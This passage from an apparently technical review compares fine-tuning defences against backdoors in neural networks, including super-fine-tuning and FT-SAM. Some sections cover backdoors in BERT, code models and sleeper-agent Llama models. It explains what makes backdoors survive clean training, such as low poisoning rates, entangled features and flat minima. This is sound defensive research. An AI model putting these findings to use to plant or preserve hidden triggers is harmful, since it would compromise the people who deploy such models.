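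The corresponding test is missing for image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues report the norms of the clean gradients but not their angle to the backdoor gradient. A reasonable guess is that the inner product is clearly negative for BadNets and near zero for Blended.

### A region where both losses are low

The formula covers one step. Wei and colleagues looked at the whole distance that fine-tuning covers. They note that an ideal defender would lower the clean loss and raise the backdoor loss at the same time, whereas plain fine-tuning does only the first. To see what happens to the second, they took the weights before fine-tuning, θ_init, and after it, θ_ft, and drew a straight line through both:

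$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \quad 0 \le t \le 2$$

The line runs from the backdoored model at t = 0 to the fine-tuned model at t = 1, then continues in the same direction. Both losses were measured along this line for BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA. The fine-tuning used all the available clean images to rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

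Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss rose for BadNets but stayed low for the other three attacks, so their triggers kept working. Fine-tuning had left the weights in a region where both losses are low. Slightly past t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on clean images alone had therefore moved the weights in a direction that removes the backdoor, but not far enough. This fits the finding that clean gradients are tiny, because once the clean loss reaches its minimum, little gradient remains to move the weights further. It also suggests two remedies, a higher learning rate and a term in the training objective that rewards moving away from the original weights.

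Wei and colleagues add a short mathematical argument. Suppose the attacker's training has brought the backdoor loss to a local minimum at θ_init. Its gradient there is zero, so the first-order term in the previous formula disappears and the curvature of the loss decides what happens:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d, \quad d = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}$$

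H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The backdoor loss rises with the square of the distance, so going twice as far raises it four times as much. Extending the line can therefore raise it much more than the original run did.

The argument fails if fine-tuning moves the weights along a flat direction. At a minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards, but it can be flat. In that case dᵀHd is zero and, to this approximation, the backdoor survives however far the weights move. The measured curves show that the directions in these four runs were not flat, but this may not hold for other models.

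Not every fine-tuning run stays in the region. In the same research group's benchmark, plain fine-tuning removed the Input-aware backdoor, even though Input-aware is one of the attacks whose backdoor loss stayed low along the line. Whether a run leaves the region seems to depend on details of training as well as on the attack.

### Low poisoning rates and entangled features

The experiments so far mostly used a poisoning rate of 10%. A real attacker would prefer a lower rate, because fewer poisoned images are harder to notice. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested whether the rate affects removal. They planted four attacks in ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 at rates from 20% down to 0.5%. They applied plain fine-tuning and linear probing, each at three learning rates, using 1,000 clean images (2% of the training data).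 They focused on results where clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

Both methods worked at rates of 10% and above. Linear probing did better than training the whole network, bringing ASR below 5% for every attack and lowering accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 5% and below, both methods failed against BadNets, Blended and SSBA, while the label-consistent attack resisted them only below 5%. The table gives the results at the two lowest rates.

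| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before | After linear probing | After plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
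| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Mean | | 89.9% | 90.9% | 74.4% |

Linear probing did not weaken the backdoors at these rates, and plain fine-tuning substantially weakened only SSBA, which was already the weakest. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two other networks and on GTSRB.

Surprisingly, a backdoor learned from 250 images was harder to remove than one learned from 5,000. To find out why, the researchers plotted the feature vectors that the network passes to its classifier head. They used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat plot so that similar points lie close together. In a Blended model with a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a cluster clearly apart from real images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together.

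A plausible reason is that 5,000 poisoned images make up half of everything labelled with the target class, so the network benefits from learning separate features for them. With 500 or fewer, the simpler solution is to map the trigger onto features that the target class already uses. If the target is "bird", the feature extractor then turns a truck with the trigger into nearly the same vector as a bird. Any classifier head that recognises birds will also call the truck a bird, so linear probing is bound to fail. Plain fine-tuning could in principle change the feature extractor, but training on clean images changes it little because it already separates birds from trucks without the trigger.

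The reverse case is less clear. When triggered images have a cluster of their own, a head could classify them correctly, but the defender has no triggered images to train it on. Min and colleagues don't explain why training on clean images alone should produce such a head. Linear probing used high learning rates, between 0.3 and 0.7, so the head may have moved far enough to lose its old response to that cluster.

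The strongest support for the explanation is an experiment in which the researchers gave the model a new random head, kept it fixed and trained only the feature extractor. Mean ASR at the two lowest rates fell to 15.1%, so forcing the features to change removed most of the backdoor effect that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker can also entangle the features deliberately. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* cites two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, as counter-examples to the common assumption that triggered images form separate clusters.

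Other evidence fits less well. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model backdoored with the Blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate, and the triggered images still formed a tight cluster in a two-dimensional plot afterwards. They cite the cluster as the reason the backdoor survived, whereas Min and colleagues say a separate cluster makes a backdoor easy to remove. Such plots distort distances, so neither interpretation should rest on them alone.

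The two groups also disagree on the basic results. At a 10% poisoning rate, plain fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor in Min and colleagues' tests but not in Zhu and colleagues', which used more clean data. At 5%, it failed against BadNets for Min and colleagues but cut the attack success rate to 2.5% for Zhu and colleagues. Several settings differed, including the learning rate used to train the poisoned models (0.1 for Min and colleagues, 0.01 for Zhu and colleagues) and the Blended trigger's share of the image (20% and 10%, respectively).

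The higher learning rate could explain the BadNets result, since Xu and colleagues also found BadNets harder to remove from models trained at 0.1. For Blended, the more visible trigger may have been easier for the network to keep separate. But Li and colleagues found that more visible triggers survived more updates, so this explanation is doubtful too.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of poisoning rates gives only limited support to the idea that lower rates make removal harder. Mean ASR after fine-tuning was 38.8% at a 10% poisoning rate and 64.2% at 5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from SIG, CLA, Trojan and WaNet, while ASR for Blended and LF rose by only one or two points. The SIG and CLA models also differed in clean accuracy, and the Trojan results vary widely between runs. The effect is clearest at poisoning rates of 1% and below, where Min and colleagues have the fullest results.

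### Why a proof that fine-tuning works does not apply

In contrast to these failures, a theorem by Li and colleagues states that enough clean training always removes a backdoor. It holds under strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount σ in every direction, like a bowl. Formally, for any two settings of the weights,

$$(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta'))^{\top}(\theta - \theta') \ge \sigma \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2$$

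Such a loss has exactly one minimum. The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient never changes abruptly, and that the defender trains on data from the original clean distribution.

The attacker minimises a mixture of the two losses, α times the poisoned loss plus (1 − α) times the clean loss, where α is the poisoning rate. Call the result θ_mix and the minimum of the clean loss alone θ*. The proof first limits the distance between them. At θ*, the gradient of the clean loss is zero, so the mixture's gradient there is just α times that of the poisoned loss. At θ_mix, the mixture's gradient is zero. Putting both facts into the strong convexity condition gives

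$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta^* \rVert \le \frac{\alpha \lVert \nabla L_p(\theta^*) \rVert}{\alpha \sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

where σ_p and σ_b are the curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. The poison can therefore pull the model only a limited distance from the clean solution. A standard result on gradient descent then shows that clean training with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t closes the gap. To come within ε of θ*, it needs a number of steps proportional to

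$$\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

Since θ* is the model that clean data alone would have produced, reaching it removes the backdoor.

Strong convexity also makes the inner product of the two gradients favourable for removing the backdoor. At θ_mix the two weighted gradients cancel, so the clean gradient points in the opposite direction to the backdoor gradient. Their inner product is −α/(1 − α) times the squared length of the backdoor gradient. Unless both gradients are zero, the first clean update weakens the backdoor. In this setting, the attacker's model is a compromise between weights that suit the ordinary task and weights that suit the backdoor.

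A deep network usually has enough weights to fit nearly all the clean images and nearly all the poisoned ones, so both gradients shrink towards zero together. The clean loss has many minima, some with a backdoor and some without, and the attacker's model is already close to one with a backdoor. The SIG and CLA models at a 10% poisoning rate are closer to the theorem's assumptions. Their backdoors reduced clean accuracy, and clean training removed them.

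Suppose a model has two weights, its clean loss is (w₁ − 1)², and its trigger works whenever w₂ is large. The clean loss doesn't depend on w₂, so training on clean data leaves w₂ unchanged and the trigger still works. The theorem doesn't apply because the clean loss has zero curvature in the w₂ direction and so isn't strongly convex.

Weight decay adds a little curvature because it shrinks w₂ slightly at every step. With Zhu and colleagues' weight decay of 0.0001 and learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 updates with momentum would shrink w₂ by only about 1%. Their penalty with γ = 0.005 is a hundred times as strong and would shrink w₂ by more than half over the same number of updates, which is consistent with the large drop in attack success rate they observed.

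The theorem's formula implies that a higher poisoning rate never shortens the clean training required to remove a backdoor, but Li and colleagues found otherwise in their experiments on deep networks. Raising the rate from very low levels helped backdoors survive more updates, but beyond a certain point survival fell, eventually to zero, for all three attacks and both datasets tested. The decline at high rates agrees with Min and colleagues' results.

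The theorem also implies that longer training should always help. When Li and colleagues raised the number of epochs per update from five to twenty, backdoors usually survived fewer updates, but the improvement was small for four times as much training per update. They suspect the weights were stuck in a local minimum above the loss's lowest point, which is impossible with a strongly convex loss. Raising the learning rate had a much larger effect.

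## Raising the learning rate

Sha and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects backdoor removal by fine-tuning backdoored classifiers at several constant rates. The classifiers were ones that a user would deploy as received. At a rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the ASR fell gradually over the 100 epochs, and at 0.1 the backdoor was gone within one epoch. Clean accuracy fell as the learning rate rose.

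### Why large steps remove more

The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a rough measure of how much training a model receives. With all of CIFAR-10 and batches of 256, an epoch has 196 updates, so one epoch at 0.1 and 100 epochs at 0.001 both total about 20. Equal totals do not seem to weaken a backdoor equally, however. In Sha and colleagues' main experiments, 100 epochs at 0.001 hardly weakened the Blended attack. Similarly, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post about Llama language models with deliberately planted backdoors, reports that higher rates removed the backdoors better even when rate times steps was equal.

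The curvature of the clean loss offers a possible reason. One update along the clean gradient g changes that loss by

$$L(\theta - \eta g) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where H is now the Hessian of the clean loss. The first term is the improvement and grows in proportion to the rate. The second is the cost of overshooting and grows with its square.

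Suppose the loss in one direction is a bowl with a curvature of 50. Each update multiplies the weights' distance from the bottom by 1 − 50η, where η is the learning rate. This factor is 0.95 at a rate of 0.001 and 0.5 at 0.01, so the weights settle at the bottom. At 0.1 it is −4, so each update crosses the bowl and lands four times as far from the bottom. The weights can settle only if the rate is below 2/50, or 0.04.

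Small steps therefore leave a backdoored model in the region where the clean and backdoor losses are both low. Steps above the limit push the weights out of that region, so the clean loss rises and the gradients grow again. The weights then keep moving until they reach a flatter region or training breaks down. Sha and colleagues did not measure curvature, so this account is only plausible. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* that backdoors in flat regions of the loss resist fine-tuning better, which fits this account.

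Large steps also disrupt the features that the model uses for ordinary images. With enough clean images, fine-tuning can rebuild those features without restoring the backdoor, because the model can't relearn the trigger from clean data.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues based a method they call super-fine-tuning on this asymmetry. It trains all the weights with the ordinary loss and changes only the learning rate, which rises and falls in cycles. The idea comes from super-convergence, the finding that cycling the learning rate can make training much faster.

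The schedule has a base rate of 0.0003 and two peak rates, 0.1 for roughly the first ten epochs and 0.001 for the rest. If a full cycle takes 500 updates, the rate at update s of a cycle is

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\text{base}} + (\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{base}})\left(1 - \left|\frac{s}{250} - 1\right|\right)$$

The table shows this calculation for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 256, assuming the researchers' setting of 500 iterations is the length of a full cycle.

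| Update | Epoch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 125 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 1.3 | 0.1 (first peak) |
| 375 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.0003 |
| 750, 1,250 and 1,750 | 3.8, 6.4 and 8.9 | 0.1 (further peaks) |
| 2,000 | 10.2 | 0.0003 (second phase begins) |
| 2,250 | 11.5 | 0.001 (first low peak) |
| 2,500 | 12.8 | 0.0003 |

Sha and colleagues use the high peaks to make the model forget the trigger quickly, and the return to the base rate after each peak preserves accuracy on clean images. In the second phase, the rate never exceeds 0.001, which is too low to disrupt the model much further. They intend these gentler cycles to reduce overfitting.

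A defender with fewer images has to adapt the schedule. With 2,500 images, ten epochs contain only 100 updates, so the rate would reach just 0.04 by the start of the second phase. Setting the length of the first phase in updates is safer than setting it in epochs.

### Results and cost

Super-fine-tuning cut the Blended attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.2% on a CIFAR-10 model used as received, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Sha and colleagues report that this took 0.089 GPU-hours, or just over five minutes. For BadNets on the same dataset, they report a fall from 95.4% to about 7%, but give the final figure as 0.9% in their comparison with other defences.

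They regard an ASR of about 8% as normal for a model without a backdoor. That is right if the triggered test images include the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, but tests usually leave that class out, and then 8% is high. A model with 94% accuracy mislabels 6% of images across nine wrong classes, so on average it would pick any particular wrong class less than 1% of the time. Some of the Blended backdoor may therefore have remained.

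Super-fine-tuning also helped in the transfer setting. Plain fine-tuning left a BadNets model with an ASR of 22.1% after 100 epochs, while super-fine-tuning reached an ASR of 9.6% within three epochs, with an accuracy of 93.6%. For a model carrying the Input-aware attack, super-fine-tuning also improved accuracy on the new task, reaching 93.7% after 100 epochs compared with 89.8% for plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning's constant learning rate was probably too low for the model to learn the new classes fully.

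The GPU times Sha and colleagues report are not quite consistent. Their figure for plain fine-tuning implies about 0.02 GPU-hours for three epochs, but they give 0.089 for three epochs of super-fine-tuning, though both figures are small.

Sha and colleagues compared super-fine-tuning with six other defences on models used as received. On CIFAR-10, the only other defence that worked against Blended was Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and then trains the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse failed to detect Input-aware, LF and WaNet, and on a CIFAR-100 model with BadNets it took 0.997 GPU-hours, versus 0.147 for super-fine-tuning. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data by isolating the examples that the model learns unusually fast, left BadNets with an ASR of 89.6%. Activation Clustering, which looks for poisoned examples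 by their effect on the network's neurons, failed against BadNets on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 58.2%.

The comparison favours super-fine-tuning because it used a complete clean copy of the training set. Anti-Backdoor Learning and Activation Clustering are designed for the harder problem of defending a model with only the poisoned data.

Super-fine-tuning reduced the leakage of private information from a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. Sha and colleagues tested for leakage because training again on the same images might make a model memorise them. They tried to infer from the model's outputs whether a given image had been in its training set, and guessed correctly 61.8% of the time before super-fine-tuning and 56.9% afterwards.

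### Whether fine-tuning is all a defender needs

The title *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* is stronger than these experiments support. The main runs used the whole clean training set, and a defender who has that could train a new model instead. Sha and colleagues trained each backdoored model for 200 epochs, which would take about 1.2 GPU-hours at the reported speed of plain fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning still takes much less compute, and the saving would matter more for a large model. With a tenth of the training set, however, the standard schedule left Blended with an ASR of 95.4%. A peak learning rate of 0.3 did remove such backdoors, but it lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

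The range of attacks was narrow too. All five attacks on complete classifiers falsify labels and used a poisoning rate of 10%, at which other researchers have found backdoors easier to remove than at lower rates. Min and colleagues tried constant learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on models trained with less poison. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, the larger learning rates worked slightly better against Blended but lowered clean accuracy more than the researchers considered acceptable. These results cast doubt on the title's claim, but they don't test super-fine-tuning itself, because the learning rates stayed well below 0.1 and did not cycle.

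Sha and colleagues trained their backdoored models at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of super-fine-tuning's peak of 0.1. A model trained at 0.1 has already taken steps of that size and may have settled in a flatter region of the loss, where the same steps would have less effect. Xu and colleagues found BadNets harder to remove from models trained with their own recipe than from models trained with BackdoorBench's, but the two groups also differed in network and poisoning rate, so the result doesn't show whether the learning rate was the cause. Super-fine-tuning needs to be tested on models trained at 0.1, because an attacker can easily choose that rate.

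Other groups mostly vary the learning rate without Sha and colleagues' cycles. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tests four rates in the fine-tuning stage of a different defence, with 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. A rate of 0.001 gave the best accuracy but failed against the Blended and LF attacks. A rate of 0.1 badly reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model could not properly relearn its ordinary task. The best compromise was 0.01. These results are consistent with the view that large steps help only when there is enough clean data to restore the lost accuracy.

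A moderate increase in the learning rate can help remove backdoors with little loss of accuracy. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may be attackers. When the honest participants used higher rates, between 0.05 and 0.5, backdoors lasted up to 79.8% less time. A rate of 0.2 brought a large improvement, with accuracy similar to that at 0.05.

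A backdoor can also disappear because the whole model has stopped working. *When the World Lies* (2026) shows this with world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions and can be used to train a robot's controller. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored world model and a clean one in the same way, then trained a new controller with each. The table gives the controllers' scores on a simulated task, without and with the trigger.

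| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model, without → with trigger | Clean model, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Reduced | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Reduced | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Reduced | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between scores with and without the trigger, but it also ruined the clean model. With reduced data, it ruined the backdoored model too. With full data, the backdoored model still scored 648 while the clean model fell to 156, which suggests that results at this rate are erratic.

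A researcher who knows the trigger can raise the peak learning rate until ASR falls. A defender who doesn't know it can measure only clean accuracy, and so can tell when the rate is too high but not when it is too low to remove the backdoor. Abad and colleagues list biased selection of settings such as the learning rate among the common faults in research on backdoor defences.

### Learning rates in transformers

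Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, usually need much lower learning rates than image classifiers. Users of BERT, an early language model, normally choose a rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) credits Kurita and colleagues with discovering in 2020 that higher rates can remove a backdoor, and tests this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. All the backdoors worked at 0.00002 and began to weaken at 0.00005. Two older attacks fell below 50% success at 0.00007, but above 0.0001 the model no longer learned its task properly, so the usable range is narrow. A third attack, which plants the backdoor deeper in the network, kept working until training failed.

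*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) also found that ASR in BERT fell sharply on three tasks as the learning rate rose. It suggests high rates as a possible defence but warns that they may harm clean performance. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) reports similar results for PLBART, a model for program code, over 30,000 steps at five rates from 0.00002 to 0.001. The model lost its backdoor quickly at the larger rates. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), where users train only a small part of a language model, the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably changed ASR.

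Fine-tuning settings also matter for models that match images with captions. CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence for such models, originally used a learning rate of 0.00001. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) describes a short search over the learning rate and other settings. The resulting settings lowered one attack's ASR by more than 50% compared with an earlier attempt to tune CleanCLIP, at nearly the same accuracy. Since several settings changed together, the learning rate may account for only part of the gain.

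Raising the learning rate barely weakens some backdoors. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) uses backdoors as watermarks, planting triggers that let owners prove a model is theirs. The watermark survived fine-tuning with little change at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and at 0.001 the model failed to learn.

The evidence from larger language models is mixed. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training that removed one known backdoor from a Llama-3.1-8B model also weakened the model's other backdoors, and this effect grew steadily with the learning rate. But in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, another 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its backdoor through two kinds of training, even when the researchers trained all the weights at "unacceptably high learning rates".

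## Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) leaves the learning rate unchanged but measures the gradient a short distance from the current weights, at a point where the clean loss is higher. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to help ordinary models generalise to new data. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues adapted it to remove backdoors, calling their method FT-SAM. In their tests, FT-SAM disabled nearly every backdoor that plain fine-tuning had left working, but another group retested it and got much less favourable results.

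### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum of the loss is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it barely raises the loss. A common measure of sharpness is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Moving the weights a distance r in that direction raises the loss by about λ_max r²/2. A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.1 if λ_max is 20, but by about 2.5 if λ_max is 500, which is more than the loss of a ten-class model that guesses at random.

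SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The radius ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Each update has two steps. The first finds the small weight change that most raises the loss, which to a first approximation points along the gradient g:

$$\epsilon = \rho \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

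The second computes the gradient at θ + ε, returns to θ and descends from there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Dividing by the length of g matters for a backdoored model, whose gradients on clean data are tiny. Because of the division, ε has length ρ however small g is, and the gradient at the displaced point can be far larger than at the original one. For example, if the loss is quadratic with a curvature of 50 and a weight is 0.001 from the minimum, the gradient is 0.05, and an ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight by 0.0005. With ρ = 0.1, SAM measures the gradient 0.101 from the minimum, where it is 5.05, and the update moves the weight by about 0.05, past the minimum and up the other side.

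Without momentum, further updates keep moving this weight about 0.03 to either side of the bottom. In a bowl with a curvature of 1, it would stay within about 0.001. SAM therefore keeps weights from settling in steep directions but barely disturbs them in flat ones. It requires a second gradient computation for every batch.

### The adaptive budget in FT-SAM

FT-SAM changes the definition of the neighbourhood so that large weights may move further than small ones. With T the diagonal matrix of absolute weights |θ₁|, |θ₂| and so on, the objective becomes

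$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert T^{-1}\epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The constraint adds up the squares of ε_i/θ_i, so it limits each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. To find the worst perturbation, Zhu and colleagues substitute u = T⁻¹ε, which turns the constraint into an ordinary limit on length, ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. For small changes, the loss is then

$$L(\theta + Tu) \approx L(\theta) + u^{\top} T g$$

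An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when u points the same way as that vector and is as long as allowed, so u = ρTg/‖Tg‖. Multiplying by T to get back to ε gives

$$\epsilon = \rho \, \frac{T^2 g}{\lVert T g \rVert_2}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 0.1, each with a gradient of 0.05, and ρ is 0.1. Then Tg is (0.1, 0.005), with a length of about 0.1, and T²g is (0.2, 0.0005). The adaptive perturbation is about (0.2, 0.0005), which changes the large weight by 10% and the small one by 0.5%. Ordinary SAM with the same ρ would give a perturbation of about (0.07, 0.07), which changes the large weight by 3.5% and the small one by 71%.

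The two kinds of ρ are therefore on different scales. Zhu and colleagues set the adaptive ρ to 2 for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but used only 0.5 with ordinary SAM because a larger value would have lowered accuracy too much. Even an adaptive ρ of 2 is small for a network with about 11 million weights, since it would change each weight by 0.06% if spread evenly.

### Whether large weights carry the backdoor

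FT-SAM targets large weights because Zhu and colleagues found that a neuron's norm correlates with its involvement in the backdoor. FT-SAM lowered norms throughout the last convolutional layer and changed the neurons with the largest norms the most. It also produced larger gradients for the neurons more involved in the backdoor, which plain fine-tuning did not.

Involvement here means how much a neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears. Neurons with large weights respond more strongly to any change in their input, so part of the correlation may not be specific to the trigger. Repeating the measurement with a harmless change to the image, such as random noise, would test this.

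Comparing ordinary SAM with the adaptive version is more informative. If backdoors were concentrated in large weights, the adaptive budget should make a big difference. The table lists attack success rates (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary SAM, ρ = 0.5 | FT-SAM, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
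| WaNet | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| SIG | 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CLA | 10.8% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Trojan | 35.5% | 14.0% | 4.1% |
| Input-aware | 65.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| LF | 93.9% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Mean ASR | 38.8% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean clean accuracy | 91.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% |

Ordinary SAM accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The adaptive budget adds about one point of accuracy and helps noticeably against Trojan, but does slightly worse against Blended.

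The simple penalty on squared weights also works fairly well. With γ = 0.01, mean ASR over six of the attacks was 6.5% and mean accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 3.1% and 92.4% for FT-SAM on the same six. Large weights seem to help backdoors survive, but a defender doesn't have to target them precisely.

### Results in the original tests

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut mean ASR over the ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%. The rise comes from the SIG and CLA models, as it does with plain fine-tuning. The closest competitor on ASR was i-BAU, which searches for input changes that act like a trigger and trains the model to resist them. It reached 5.7%, but accuracy fell to 88.2%.

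The runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the plain fine-tuning baseline, so the improvement doesn't come from longer training. The improvement also held with 500 clean images instead of 2,500, where the ten results average 2.2% ASR and 90.4% accuracy.

The other datasets gave similar results, although accuracy on Tiny ImageNet suffered:

| Dataset and network | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after | ρ |
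|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 89.6% → 1.2% | 56.4% → 52.2% | 8 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.7% → 0.6% | 97.4% → 97.0% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 87.4% → 2.8% | 87.9% → 89.2% | 6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19-BN | 81.7% → 1.5% | 51.0% → 50.7% | 6 |
| GTSRB, VGG19-BN | 83.6% → 0.5% | 97.0% → 96.8% | 6 |

The loss of four points on Tiny ImageNet compares with 0.6 for plain fine-tuning. That is the clearest cost of FT-SAM in these tests.

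Zhu and colleagues also varied ρ from 1 to 8 against four of the harder attacks, on CIFAR-10 models with a 5% poisoning rate. Small values sometimes left part of the backdoor, and large ones can reduce accuracy when clean data is limited. They conclude that the results are not very sensitive to ρ, but they used values of 2, 6 and 8 for different datasets and networks. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure the effect of ρ on accuracy, but not how much of the backdoor remains.

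FT-SAM can replace plain fine-tuning as the last stage of another defence, but the combination isn't always better than FT-SAM alone. When FT-SAM followed the pruning stage of fine-pruning, the CLA attack still succeeded 33.8% of the time and the LF attack 17.4%. With FT-SAM alone, the rates were 3.5% and 3.8%.

### Retests by other researchers

Min and colleagues tested SAM under conditions more favourable to the attacker. They poisoned 5%, 1% or 0.5% of the training images and fine-tuned ResNet-18 models on 2% clean data. The official FT-SAM code was not yet public, so they wrote a simplified version that replaced the optimiser in plain fine-tuning with SAM. They raised ρ to 8 for CIFAR-10 because 2 was not enough in their experiments.

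After fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization, the mean attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 22.1%, almost nine times the original figure, at about 92% accuracy. On GTSRB the mean ASR was 22.7%, and the Blended attack survived at every poisoning rate, with an ASR between 42% and 76%. Feature shift tuning, Min and colleagues' competing method, reduced mean ASR to 0.5% on the same CIFAR-10 models, so the backdoors could be removed.

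The lower poisoning rates explain part of the gap. Averaged over six attacks, ASR after SAM was 11.5% at a 5% poisoning rate, 14.5% at 1% and 36.9% at 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues tested no rates below 1%. But the two groups' results also differ at the two rates they both tested. The table covers the five attacks common to both studies.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 5%: Zhu and colleagues | 5%: Min and colleagues | 1%: Zhu and colleagues | 1%: Min and colleagues |
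|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| Blended | 8.3% | 40.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| WaNet | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SSBA | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| SIG | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 17.3% |
| Mean | 3.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 11.8% |

The larger ρ is unlikely to be the cause, since Min and colleagues raised it because the smaller value was less effective at removing backdoors. The smaller share of clean data is also an unlikely cause, because FT-SAM worked with only 1% in the original tests, at least against models with a 10% poisoning rate.

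The simplified implementation could affect the results, but it probably kept the adaptive budget. An ordinary SAM perturbation of length 8 would be sixteen times as long as the one Zhu and colleagues considered safe, and would very likely have pushed accuracy below 92%. Even if the adaptive part was missing, the original ablation suggests it changes mean ASR by less than two points.

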